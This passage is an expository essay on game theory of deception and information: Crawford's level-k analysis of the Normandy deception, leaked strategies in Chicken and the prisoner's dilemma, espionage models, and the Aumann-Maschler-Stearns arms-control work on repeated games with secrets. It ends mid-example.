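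The sophisticated defender loses every time he meets a sophisticated attacker, but he holds no false belief, so it is questionable whether he has been deceived. In the example, he correctly thinks that an attacker who says "Calais" is equally likely to go to either place. He loses only 0.2 on average, because he stops all the simple attackers, while believers lose 1.04. Crawford's 2003 abstract describes rational players in cases like this as "not themselves fooled", and in *Deceived while Rational* (2019) he put "deceived" in quotation marks when writing about them. The real German commanders look more like believers, since they still thought in August that Patton's army group existed.

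### Counting steps of reasoning

The simple types come from a theory called level-k reasoning. A level-0 player follows some naive rule. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. Each player above level 0 understands the game accurately but assumes his opponent thinks exactly one step less than he does.

Crawford's clearest illustration is from the Chinese historical novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao is fleeing and can take the easy Main Road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, lights campfires along the Huarong Road and must choose where to lie in wait.

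- **Level 0:** Cao Cao takes the fires at face value and flees by the Main Road.
- **Level 1:** Kongming expects this, so he lights the fires on the Huarong Road and waits on the Main Road.
- **Level 2:** Cao Cao expects that trick, so he takes the Huarong Road.
- **Level 3:** Kongming expects Cao Cao to see through the trick, so he waits beside his own fires.

In the novel, Cao Cao reasons at level 2, citing the maxim that "a show of force is best where you are weak". Kongming reasons at level 3 and catches him. In the Normandy game, the same four steps produce the believer, the liar, the inverter and the truth-teller.

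Experiments support the idea that people reason through only a few steps. In *Modeling Strategic Communication* (2017), Crawford reports that estimates put most people at levels 1 to 3, with few or none at level 0. He describes one test, a betting game by Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014), in which three states of the world are equally likely. Player 1 learns whether the state is C, and player 2 learns whether it is A. Each then bets or passes. If both bet, they receive the payoffs below, and otherwise each gets 10.

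| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

Player 2 won't bet if he knows the state is A, since he would get 0. When player 1 knows only that the state is A or B, his bet will therefore count only in B, where he gets 5, so he should pass. Player 1 is then willing to bet only in C, where player 2 would get 5, so player 2 should pass too, and no bet takes place in equilibrium.

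Yet half the subjects bet. A level-1 player ignores what his opponent's willingness to bet reveals. If everyone reasoned that way, all the player 1s and 67 percent of the player 2s would bet, well above the rates the researchers saw. They found groups of subjects who behaved like level-1, level-2 and level-3 players, and another group whose choices looked irrational. A mixture of levels fitted the results better than equilibrium or any single level.

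This supports the counting of steps, but the subjects sent no messages. Crawford also assumes that people start from the literal meaning of an enemy's message, and he called the evidence for that limited. In some of the experiments he cites in support, receivers trusted advice from biased senders too much, but those players had some interests in common.

### What a defender can afford to ignore

A German commander in Crawford's game could have held his average loss to 0.58 by ignoring the Allies' free messages, so they could deceive him only if he chose to give them weight. A defender's vulnerability is how much more than 0.58 he can lose. A defender who believes the messages can lose 1.4, so his vulnerability is 0.82. One who always guards Calais can lose 1, so his is 0.42. The sophisticated defender accepts that 0.42 because he expects to meet mostly simple attackers, and in the example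 this is the right choice.

Real commanders also see evidence that takes great effort to fake. Hresko (2010), in *Quicksilver IV*, a US Air Force thesis on the air operations in support of Fortitude, points out that Allied aircrews struck real military targets with real bombs. He estimates that these raids took up as much as half of the Allied bombing effort before the invasion. Because the bombing was real, the Germans could not have exposed it as a sham, as they might have exposed the spy network or the fake radio traffic.

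Hendricks and McAfee, in *Feints* (2006), modelled deception of this kind, which takes substantial resources. Their attacker divides a fixed force between two places, and the defender sees a noisy signal of the division before placing his own troops. If the signal reveals little, the attacker always puts most of his force into the real attack. If it reveals a lot, he feints only some of the time, but then puts more than half his force into the feint. Crawford objected that faking an invasion had taken few resources compared with dividing an army, and that a model with two identical places can't explain why the Allies feinted at Calais and not at Normandy. His first objection seems right for the dummy boats and Garbo's letters but not for the bombing.

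A commander can expect to lose more if he ignores evidence that his enemy can't fully control. Suppose German reconnaissance identifies the true target 70 percent of the time, however hard the Allies try to disguise it. A commander who ignores the reports can still hold his average loss to 0.58. If he defends Calais whenever a report names it, and about one time in nine when a report names Normandy, he can hold that loss to 0.375 wherever the Allies attack. He is still playing safe, but his strategy now depends on the evidence.

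It is hard to judge how much an enemy gave up by supplying a piece of evidence. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, Garbo wrote to the Germans that a convoy had sailed in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter carried a postmark from well before the landings, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late to be of use. On 5 June 1944 he told his controllers to listen at three the next morning for an urgent message, in which he would warn them that the invasion force was leaving. Their radio operator missed the appointment, and Garbo's reputation rose further when they realised what they had missed. The warnings did the Allies almost no harm, even though a loyal Allied agent would seem to have no reason to give such things away.

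The false messages also led the Germans to misjudge which game they were in. Crawford's defender knows that the message comes from an enemy, but Garbo's German controllers thought he was on their side, which would have given them good reason to believe his reports. On 29 July, more than seven weeks after the landing, they told him that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

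## Leaked plans in Chicken and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The Germans lost in 1944 because they acted on false reports. In a mixed-motive game, a player can also lose by receiving a true report, if the other player knows that he will receive it.

### Chicken with one driver watching

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each must either swerve or go straight. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves they crash. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

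| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A goes straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, both choose at random. If B swerves with probability p, A expects 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from swerving and 4p from going straight. These are equal at p = 2/3, so each driver swerves two times in three and expects 8/3. Either driver can guarantee the safe payoff of 2 by swerving.

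Now suppose A has to move first, B sees the move, and both know this. B will swerve if A goes straight, because 2 is better than 0, and will go straight if A swerves. A is therefore choosing between 4 and 2, and he goes straight. A gains from the leak of his own action, while B, who knows exactly what A is doing, gets 2, which is less than the 8/3 he could expect when both drivers chose at random, without seeing each other's move.

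The leak hurts B because A knows about it. If B secretly sees A's move while A keeps randomising, B goes straight when A swerves and swerves when A goes straight. B's average payoff rises to 10/3, and A's stays at 8/3.

A may also only suspect a leak. Let e be the probability that B can see A's move, and suppose A can't tell whether B sees it. If e is below 1/2, all three equilibria survive. In the equilibrium where both randomise, A's average payoff is 8/3 − 4e/3 and B's is 8/3 + 2e/3, so a 30 percent chance of a leak leaves A with about 2.27 and B with about 2.87. If e is above 1/2, A should always go straight. Even if B always went straight when he couldn't see A's move, A would get 4e on average by going straight and only 2 by swerving. B expects A to go straight, so he swerves and gets 2 whether or not he can see. A small chance of a leak can therefore hurt the driver whose move leaks,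 but a large chance helps him.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes how seeing the first move hurts the second player in games where moving first is an advantage. B could protect himself by putting on a blindfold, but only if A sees him do it. If A doesn't know about the blindfold, A still goes straight, and B can no longer react.

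### What a leader can gain

A's move commits him to going straight, and his Stackelberg value in Chicken is 4. He can count on this payoff only if B is watching. If B isn't, A may crash and get 0, so going straight has a vulnerability of 2, which is his entire safe payoff.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, analysed games in which a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a mixed one, and a follower then chooses a best reply. They proved that in two-player games the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as his equilibrium payoffs when both players choose simultaneously. The leader can always commit to the strategy he would have used in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The follower's old reply is still a best reply, so if he keeps to it, the leader gets the same payoff as before, and some other commitment may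 earn him more. Ties complicate the proof, because a follower with two equally good replies might choose the one that is worse for the leader.

The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and both want to obey. The leader's payoff is an average over the actions that the mediator might recommend to the follower, so at least one of those actions must give the leader that average or more. He can commit to the mixture that the follower would expect from him after that recommendation, which makes the recommended action a best reply. Most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

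A leader may want his mixed strategy to leak, but not the action he draws from it. Suppose a tram company decides each day whether to inspect tickets, and a passenger decides whether to pay. Each payoff pair lists the company's payoff first.

| | Passenger pays | Passenger rides free |
|---|---|---|
| Company inspects | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Company does not inspect | 4, 1 | 0, 2 |

If neither the company nor the passenger knows the other's plan, then in the only equilibrium the company inspects half the time, the passenger pays half the time, and the company gets 2. If the company publicly commits to inspecting slightly more than half the time, the passenger always pays and the company gets almost 3.5. But if the passenger finds out each morning whether there will be an inspection, they pay only on inspection days, and the company gets about 1.5. The company's best response to this leak is to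 inspect every day, which earns 3.

The company's commitment also needs enforcement, because once the passenger has decided to pay, the company would prefer to skip the inspection and get 4. But in Chicken, A still wants to go straight once B has decided to swerve. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), whenever the best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's best reply form an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so the leader has no reason to switch. The result excludes degenerate games, which involve certain ties.

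### When it is better not to know

In a two-player zero-sum game, extra information can't lower its holder's equilibrium payoff, because he can ignore it and play his maximin strategy. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* confirms that each player in such games gains from knowing more. His opponent loses the same amount, as the hider did when bits leaked. In Chicken, B can also ignore what he sees, but doing so no longer guarantees him 8/3, because A changes his behaviour once he knows that B can see.

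A guessing game shows how much the outcome can depend on what each player knows. A card is red or black with equal probability. One player guesses the colour aloud, and then the other guesses. If they name the same colour, right or wrong, each gets $2. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

| Who knows the colour beforehand | First guesser's expected payoff | Second guesser's expected payoff |
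|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3 | $3 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |
| Only the first guesser, and the second is aware of it | $2 | $2 |
| Only the first guesser, secretly | $6 | $0 |
| Only the second guesser | $1 | $4 |

When neither player knows the colour, the second names the opposite of the first player's guess, and each has an even chance of winning $6. When both know it, both name the true colour and share a smaller total. If only the first player knows it and the second is aware of this, the second copies his guess, which lowers each player's expected payoff by a dollar. If the first player knew the colour secretly, his expected payoff would double.

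Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, used examples to show that information can help everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. These effects are absent only in zero-sum games whose players hold common beliefs. Players may prefer not to have public information even in coordination games, where it would seem certain to help.

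*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which more information always benefits every player. In these games, full information must make available a single pair of payoffs that is best for both players. If the best available outcomes instead require a trade-off between the players, one can construct a game with the same range of payoffs in which at least one player would prefer to know less.

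Information can also do harm by preventing an agreement. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, credit Hirshleifer (1971) with pointing out that public information can have a negative value. Suppose hail will destroy one of two farmers' harvests, and neither farmer knows whose. If both dislike risk, they will insure each other by agreeing to share whatever survives. But if a forecaster first announces which farm the hail will hit, the farmer whose harvest is safe has no reason to agree. The forecast saves no crops, and before hearing it both farmers would have preferred that nobody make it.

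An outsider can exploit such effects without lying. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, considered a "maven", someone who has relevant information but doesn't play. They measured the maven's power to manipulate a game by the set of outcomes he can make its unique equilibrium by passing on information. In the guessing game, someone who has seen the card can cost each player a dollar by announcing its colour, or cost the first player $2 by telling only the second.

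In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) objected to the usual way of showing that information hurts a player, which is to compare the equilibria of two different games. He argued for making the comparison within one larger game, and proved that a player whose information alone improves can't be worse off in equilibrium there. The version of Chicken in which A only suspects a leak is such a game. B gets at least as much when he can see A's plan as when he can't, because A behaves the same way in both cases. Neyman's guarantee doesn't apply if A learns that B can see the plan, but it does distinguish the benefit of seeing the plan from the harm caused by A knowing about it.

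Awaya and Krishna found a different disadvantage of being well informed. Two players decide whether to invest in a project that is equally likely to be worth −1, 0.8 or 2 to each of them. If both invest, each gets that value. A player who invests alone gets the value minus 1, and a player who stays out gets 0. Player 1 knows the value, but player 2 sees only a signal, which is always bad when the value is −1, always good when it is 2, and equally likely to be good or bad when it is 0.8. In the only equilibrium, player 2 invests after a good signal and player 1 invests unless the value is −1.

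The players do equally well at −1 and at 2. At 0.8, player 1 invests without knowing whether player 2 will join him, and averages 0.3. Player 2 averages 0.4, because she invests only after a good signal, when she can be sure he will invest too. He knows more about the project, but she can predict him better than he can predict her. This only compares the two players, so it doesn't show that player 1 would gain by knowing less.

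### When a strategy might leak

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round a player gains nothing by seeing the other's action in advance.

A strategy for a repeated game contains much more than a strategy for a single round, because it specifies how a player will respond to everything the other might do. In *Information leakage forces cooperation* (1988; journal version 1989), Matsui studied two-person repeated games with some probability of espionage. He used subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires each player's strategy to remain a best response after any sequence of moves.

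A simplified model shows how a leak can have the effect in Matsui's title. Two players, A and B, repeat the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A player's overall payoff is the weighted average of his payoffs in each round, so getting 3 in every round gives him 3. Both players choose strategies before the first round. There is then a small probability that B sees A's strategy and can revise his own, and an equal probability that A sees B's and can do the same. A player doesn't find out directly whether his own strategy has leaked.

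Without leaks, it is an equilibrium for both players to defect forever, which gives each of them 1. With leaks, A can do better by defecting in the first round and afterwards cooperating only if B has cooperated in every earlier round. If B hasn't seen this strategy, he defects as before and A still gets 1. If B has seen it, his best reply is to cooperate from the start. He gets 0 in the first round and 3 in every later one, for an average of 2.7, and A averages 3.1. Since A loses nothing if his strategy stays secret and gains if it leaks, permanent defection by both is no longer an equilibrium, however small the chance of a leak.

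If both players adopt A's new strategy, they still defect forever whenever nothing leaks. But either player can now imitate a spy by cooperating in the first round without having seen anything. If the other rewards this as expected, the imitator averages 2.7 instead of 1. This is worth doing as long as leaks are rare, so the new pair of strategies isn't an equilibrium either.

Cooperation survives the leaks. If each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever, a spy who discovers this strategy can do no better than cooperate. A also can't profit by changing his strategy to exploit a spy. If the change doesn't affect how A treats an uninformed B, a spy can act as if he were uninformed and get 3, and A can't average more than 3 when B gets that much. If the change disrupts cooperation with an uninformed B, A loses more than he could gain from an occasional spy.

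A player whose strategy might leak can also demand better terms. A could demand ten rounds of unreturned cooperation, instead of one, before he starts to cooperate. A spy would still accept, since he would average 1.05 instead of 1, and A would average 3.65. As in Chicken, most of the gain goes to the player whose plan leaks. But if A demands so much that a spy gains nothing by accepting, nobody has a reason to imitate a spy, so this simple argument doesn't rule out every equilibrium in which the players usually defect.

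The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **The whole strategy leaks.** If B learned only that A would defect in the first round, he would have no reason to cooperate.
- **The leak is accurate.** If A could plant a false strategy, as the Allies planted Garbo's reports, B might cooperate for nothing. If B suspected this, he would ignore the leak.
- **The game has no known last round.** In a known final round both players would defect, so a promise to cooperate in the round before would not be credible either, and so on back to the start.
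- **The players care enough about the future.** With these payoffs, each round must count more than a third as much as the one before. Otherwise a spy does better by defecting.
- **The players can see each other's moves clearly.** A player who often mistakes defection for cooperation will reward partners who have offered him nothing.

A leak can support cooperation even in a single round, by deterring defection rather than by conveying an offer as it does in the repeated game. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), two firms decide behind closed doors whether to cooperate, and each thinks its decision might leak in time for the other to change course. With the payoffs above, suppose a firm expects its rival to cooperate unless it learns of a planned defection, in which case the rival will defect too. If the probability of a leak is e, defecting earns 4 − 3e on average, so cooperating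 is at least as good once e reaches 1/3. If a lone defector got only 3.1, a probability of about 5 percent would be enough. The paper suggests that two countries might even benefit from spying on each other.

### Paying for a look

In the repeated game, leaks happened by chance. In Solan and Yariv's *Games with espionage* (2004), one player can instead buy information about the other's strategy before play begins, though that information may be wrong. Wang (2024) explains in *Strategically Acting on Information* that this espionage has two opposing effects. The spy gains from what he learns, but his target, aware of the spying, can use it to commit to a strategy and gain the advantage of moving first.

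Solan and Yariv applied their model to a chain store facing a possible competitor. Suppose the store gets 2 and the competitor gets 0 if the competitor stays out, each gets 1 if the competitor enters and the store accommodates it, and the store gets 0 and the competitor gets −2 if the store responds to entry with a price war. Without spying, the threat of a price war isn't credible, so the competitor enters and the store accommodates it. If the store could visibly commit to a price war, the competitor would stay out and the store would get 2 instead of 1.

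Now suppose the competitor can buy a report on the store's policy and choose how accurate it is. The competitor won't pay for a report if it can already predict the policy, so if it buys one, the store must be choosing its policy at random. Let r be the probability that the report is right, and suppose the competitor enters only if the report predicts accommodation. A store that fights keeps the competitor out with probability r and earns 2r on average. A store that accommodates faces entry with probability r and earns r + 2(1 − r) = 2 − r on average. The store is willing to randomise only if these averages are equal, which requires r = 2/3.

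The price of accuracy doesn't appear in this calculation. Solan and Yariv found that in two-by-two games, outside degenerate cases, the cost of information determines whether the spy buys it but not which information he buys. He also acts on the information as though it were certain, even though he knows it may be wrong. In the example, if the report were perfectly accurate, the store would always fight because the competitor would always find out, so the report would tell the competitor nothing new.

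When the competitor buys the report, the store averages 4/3, more than the 1 it gets when there is no spying. The competitor gets at most 2/3 before paying for the report, so the option to spy has made it worse off. The game still has an equilibrium in which the store always accommodates and the competitor buys nothing. But once the store sometimes fights, the competitor can't avoid the loss by declining to buy. Solan and Yariv found that in chain-store games of this kind, espionage occurs exactly when the target's Stackelberg payoff differs from its payoff in the perfect equilibrium without spying. The 1998 version of *Games with Espionage* describes a population of stores in which some accommodate and others fight if spying is cheap enough.

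Noise can restore the spy's advantage. Suppose B's report of A's move in Chicken is right 90 percent of the time, and both drivers expect A to swerve and B to go straight. If B is told that A is going straight, he dismisses the report as an error and goes straight anyway. A therefore can't gain by departing from what B expects, and B gets 4. If the report were always right, B would have to believe it and swerve, so A could get the 4 by going straight.

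The effect of spying also depends on whether the target knows how accurate the spy is. Wang describes a model by Barrachina and colleagues (2014) in which a potential competitor spies on a monopolist that may expand its capacity to keep rivals out. If both firms know how accurate the spying is, the monopolist benefits, and more so as accuracy rises. If only the competitor knows, greater accuracy benefits the competitor.

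Wolfstetter (2016) examined a spy who reveals one firm's pricing to another when the two sell similar but not identical products. The spying can benefit both firms, depending on whether they both know about the spy and whether the target knows who it is. A target with low costs would prefer not to have a spy. However, firing a known spy never benefits the target, because the rival draws unfavourable conclusions from the dismissal.

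## Secrets given away by use in the arms control studies of the 1960s

A player can give away a secret just by acting on it. Suppose someone learns that a small company has just developed a very profitable product. If he buys a large block of its shares, other traders will notice, guess the reason and drive up the price. Hart (1982) used this example in *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* to show that the buyer's order has to be small enough to escape attention but large enough to be worth placing.

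The theory of how using a secret can give it away came out of the Cold War. In 1964 Mathematica, a consulting firm that the game theorists Oskar Morgenstern and Harold Kuhn had set up in Princeton, began working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on the Geneva disarmament talks with the Soviet Union. The team included the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, and Richard Stearns joined them later. In Hart's *An interview with Robert Aumann* (2006), Aumann recalled that he and Maschler were struck that the same two sides met again and again, and that neither knew how many weapons the other had. An American proposal could therefore affect what the Soviet side believed about the American arsenal, and so what it did in later rounds. According to the publisher's description of the book in which Aumann and his colleagues later collected their work, neither side even knew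 how much it would gain from a given agreement.

The arms control talks led researchers to ask how far a government should act on what it alone knows if it will face the same opponent again. The main worry, according to Forges (2019) in *Games with incomplete information*, was that the United States would reveal its information by using it, which could be disastrous in the long run. Aumann summarized the answer as "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it".

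The team wrote its reports between 1966 and 1968, but they were very hard to find for years. In *Reviews and Comments*, Sorin recalls that in 1978 he knew them only by codes such as ACDA ST/80, until a colleague gave him copies. MIT Press published them as a book in 1995.

### How much of a secret to use

In the basic model, two players repeat a zero-sum game. Before the first round, chance picks one of two payoff tables, A or B, and only the informed player learns which. In every round he chooses a row while his opponent chooses a column. Both then see both choices, but the opponent doesn't see the payoffs, since they could reveal the table. Each player cares about his average payoff over a very large number of rounds.

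In a standard example from Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (2018), the two tables are equally likely. Each number is the informed player's payoff and the opponent's loss.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table A, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table B, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table B, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the players met only once, the informed player should choose top in A and bottom in B. He would then expect 2 whichever column his opponent chose. But if he does this repeatedly, his opponent can tell from the first row he plays which table they are using. From then on the opponent chooses middle in A and left in B, and the informed player gets 0.

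The informed player could instead hide the secret completely by ignoring it. The opponent would then face the average of the two tables, in which either row gives the informed player 2 on the left, 2 in the middle and 0 on the right. The opponent would always choose right, and the informed player would again get 0.

The informed player does better by giving away part of his secret. Before the first round, he privately draws a row at random, with odds that depend on the payoff table, and then plays that row in every round.

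| | Chance of always playing top | Chance of always playing bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Table A | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Table B | 1/4 | 3/4 |

If the opponent knows these odds and sees top, his belief that the table is A rises from 1/2 to 3/4. With that belief, the top row gives the informed player an average of 3 on the left, 1 in the middle and 1 on the right. If the opponent sees bottom, his belief falls to 1/4, and the bottom row gives averages of 1, 3 and 1. The informed player therefore averages at least 1 whatever his opponent does.

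The lottery works because it leaves the opponent without a good reply. An opponent who knows nothing is safe in the right column, and one who is certain of the table is safe in the middle or left column. If he believes there is a 3/4 chance that the table is A, he risks losing 4 in the middle column if it is B, and 2 in the right column if it is A. Seeing the row gives him only about 0.19 of a bit of information on average, while a true answer to "Is it table A?" would have given him one bit.

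### The concave envelope

To find the best amount to reveal in general, let p be the probability the opponent gives to table A, and let u(p) be the most the informed player can guarantee if he never uses his secret. In the example,

$$u(p)=\min\{\,4p,\;4(1-p),\;|4p-2|\,\}.$$

The three terms are what he gets against left, middle and right. The graph of u has two peaks of height 1, at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, and falls to 0 between them at p = 1/2. The lottery moves the players from p = 1/2 to one of the peaks.

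The informed player can produce any set of beliefs whose average is the belief his opponent started with. To send signal s with overall probability $\lambda_s$ and leave the opponent with belief $p_s$, he sends it with probability $\lambda_s p_s/p$ in table A and $\lambda_s(1-p_s)/(1-p)$ in table B. If p were 0.4, for example, he could move the belief to 3/4 with probability 0.3 and to 1/4 with probability 0.7, and still guarantee 1.

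Aumann and Maschler proved that he can do no better than this in the long run. The value of the infinitely repeated game is

$$\operatorname{cav}u(p)=\max\Big\{\sum_s\lambda_s\,u(p_s)\;:\;\sum_s\lambda_s\,p_s=p\Big\},$$

where the $\lambda_s$ are probabilities. This function is the concave envelope of u, the lowest concave curve that never dips below it. To draw it, stretch a string over the graph of u. In the example the string runs flat from one peak to the other, so the value at p = 1/2 is 1. Below 1/4 or above 3/4 it lies along the graph itself, and the informed player should reveal nothing.

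Renault's proof shows why the informed player can't beat this value by leaking the secret very slowly. If the opponent knows the informed player's strategy and updates his belief after every row, that belief can't keep moving forever, because the squares of its changes add up to at most p(1 − p) on average, which is 1/4 if he starts at even odds. The expected size of the change in any round matches how much the informed player's choice of row depends on the table. So after enough rounds the informed player must be playing almost the same way in A as in B. He then earns little more than u at whatever belief he has created, and since those beliefs average out to p, his overall payoff can't exceed the concave envelope.

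Not every secret calls for a lottery. According to the section titles in Aumann's 2025 reprint of *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*, the team's first report covered a case in which a player can't benefit from his information in the long run, one in which he should disclose it and one in which he should disclose part of it. Renault gives simple tables for the first two:

| | Table A | Table B | Best long-run policy | Payoff |
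|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret worth hiding | 1 for top and left, otherwise 0 | 1 for bottom and right, otherwise 0 | Ignore the secret and choose a row at random | 1/4 |
| Secret worth using openly | −1 for bottom and right, otherwise 0 | −1 for top and left, otherwise 0 | Top in A, bottom in B | 0 |

In the second case, the opponent learns the table at once but can't use the knowledge. Hiding the secret would lower the informed player's payoff by 1/4 per round.

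### Guarding against a bluff

The opponent in the main example usually doesn't know the informed player's odds, so he can't be sure what a row means. If he takes each row at face value, he answers top with middle and bottom with left. The informed player can then play bottom in A and top in B and collect 4 in almost every round. If the opponent ignores the rows and always chooses right, the informed player can use his secret openly and collect 2. The opponent's safe payoff is −1, so his vulnerability is 3 if he takes the rows at face value and 1 if he ignores them.

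The uninformed player can reduce it to 0 with a simple rule. He plays right in the first round. After seeing top, he tosses a coin between middle and right for the next round, and after seeing bottom, between left and right. In table A, the informed player then expects 1 whenever he repeats his last row, 3 when he switches from bottom to top and −1 when he switches from top to bottom. He can't switch to top twice without switching back in between, so the gains and losses cancel. In table B, the 3 and the −1 change places. Over T rounds, the informed player's average is at most 1 + 1/T, which is 2 for a single round and 1.01 for a hundred.

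This rule doesn't require the uninformed player to form any belief about the table, and neither does the general method, which rests on a 1956 theorem by David Blackwell. In the general method, the uninformed player keeps a running average of what the informed player would have earned under each possible table, and chooses his columns so that none of these averages stays above its limit. Because he controls all the averages at once, he never has to decide whether a signal is honest.

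These results cover games in which only one side has a secret, but both governments in Geneva had secrets. When both players hold private information, the infinitely repeated game may have no value. Renault describes an example by Mertens and Zamir in which one player can guarantee himself only −1/4, while the other cannot hold him below 0. A player who knows his opponent's strategy can gain by waiting. As Sorin explains, he reveals nothing until he has extracted nearly all the information his opponent will give, and only then uses his own.

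### Signals that both sides want

In a zero-sum game, the informed player reveals something only because he can't profit from his secret otherwise. When the players share some interests, he may want the other side to know the secret, but the difficulty is convincing them that it's true. In Hart's stock market example, a large purchase might come from someone who knows nothing and only wants others to think he knows something.

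In 1968, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns studied this problem using what they called joint plans, in which the informed player sends a signal and both players then follow a course of action that depends on it. In a small arms control example, one country knows whether its arsenal is large or small, and the other thinks the two equally likely. In each period they can make deep cuts, shallow cuts or none. The informed country's payoff is listed first, and both get 0 if there are no cuts.

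| Informed country's arsenal | Deep cuts | Shallow cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 1, 3 | 3, −3 |
| Small | −1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the two countries made deep cuts after a report of a large arsenal and shallow cuts after a report of a small one, a country with a large arsenal would lie, because shallow cuts are worth 3 to it and deep cuts only 1. They can remove this temptation by agreeing to make shallow cuts in only one period out of three after a report of "small". Lying then earns a country with a large arsenal an average of 1, the same as telling the truth. A country with a small arsenal gets 2/3 if it reports honestly and −1 if it doesn't. The agreement makes a report of "small" credible, but an honest country with a small arsenal gives up two thirds of the cuts it could have had.

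A country can also cheat by breaking the agreed schedule, for example by keeping weapons it was due to scrap. Suppose that the other side can see this and that either country can hold its rival to a payoff of 0 by refusing all further cuts. One period's gain from cheating does not change a country's long-run average payoff, but losing all future cuts lowers it. The threat of refusing further cuts can therefore deter breaches of the schedule. Nobody can detect a false report, so the plan must ensure that a country gains nothing by making one.

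Renault states the general conditions for a joint plan to be an equilibrium:

- **Honest signals.** In each possible state of affairs, the informed player expects the same payoff from every signal he might send, and no more from any other signal.
- **A reason for the uninformed player to stay.** After each signal, the agreed course gives him at least what he could secure if the informed player turned against him.
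- **A punishment for the informed player.** The uninformed player must be able to hold him to his agreed payoff or less in every state at once, since he may still not know which state is the true one.

The last condition draws on the zero-sum theory. The uninformed player can use Blackwell's running tallies to punish a partner whose secret he doesn't fully know.

The informed player can use his first few actions as a code, so he doesn't need a separate channel for the signal. Those few rounds don't affect the long-run average payoff.

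### A coin that neither side controls

Players may also have to choose between two agreements when each side prefers a different one. In the mixed-motive version of their chase, Holmes prefers to meet at Canterbury and Moriarty at Dover. Tossing a coin would be fair, but neither man has reason to trust a toss made by the other.

Aumann, Maschler and Stearns solved this with the jointly controlled lottery. Both players announce 0 or 1 at the same time. The players go to Canterbury if the numbers match and to Dover if they differ.

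| | Moriarty announces 0 | Moriarty announces 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes announces 0 | Canterbury | Dover |
| Holmes announces 1 | Dover | Canterbury |

If Holmes picks his number by tossing a fair coin, the chance of a match is 1/2 whichever number Moriarty announces, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Each man can therefore protect himself by randomising honestly, which leaves the other nothing to gain by cheating. Both also want to obey the result, because each does best to go where he expects the other to be. Their expected payoff is 3/2 each, compared with 2/3 when they chose their stations independently. They can produce other odds, such as one in four, by repeating the procedure.

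The announcements have to be simultaneous, because if Moriarty hears Holmes's number first, he can choose the station himself. Even an unreliable tip would help him, as the ticket clerk's report did in the pure-conflict game.

Hart proved in 1982, in a paper published in a journal in 1985, that every equilibrium payoff of these repeated games can come from a "master plan" made up only of signals and lotteries. When the informed player sends a signal, his opponent's belief changes, but his own expected payoff stays the same, because otherwise he would have picked a better signal. A lottery changes the players' expected payoffs without changing the belief, since its outcome is unrelated to the secret. The sequence of signals and lotteries may be long or even endless, but it leads towards a course of play that reveals nothing more, with punishments for anyone who departs from it. Sorin notes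 that almost 20 years passed between the first examples of such plans and Hart's proof.

Hart pointed out that jointly controlled lotteries matter only in non-zero-sum games, because players in pure conflict have no agreements to choose between.

### Why a long conversation can achieve more

Even two people who will act only once can exchange signals and hold lotteries by talking beforehand. Aumann and Hart worked out every equilibrium payoff that such talk can produce when one side is better informed. They showed that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even though only one of the speakers has private information.

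This is surprising, because the informed player could apparently put everything he will reveal into one message. Forges had found examples in the 1980s in which he does better by speaking twice, and she later turned one into a job interview. A simpler interview shows why. A candidate is equally likely to be good at sales, accounts or research, and only he knows which. The employer can offer a job in one of these fields, a general job that mixes sales and accounts, or nothing. The candidate's payoff is listed first.

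| Candidate is good at | Sales job | Accounts job | General job | Research job | No job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 4, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 1.5 |
| Accounts | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 4, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 1.5 |
| Research | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 3 | 0, 1.5 |

If the employer and the candidate don't talk, the employer does best to hire nobody. If he asks the candidate to name his field and offers the matching job, a salesman gets 1 by telling the truth and 2 by claiming to be a researcher, so he lies. If the employer asks only whether the candidate is a researcher, and gives everyone else the general job, the salesman is happy to be honest, but a researcher lies because he gets 4 from the general job instead of 2.

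A conversation in three rounds avoids both lies:

1. The candidate says whether he is a researcher. If he says yes, he gets the research job.
2. If he says no, he and the employer each announce 0 or 1 at the same moment.
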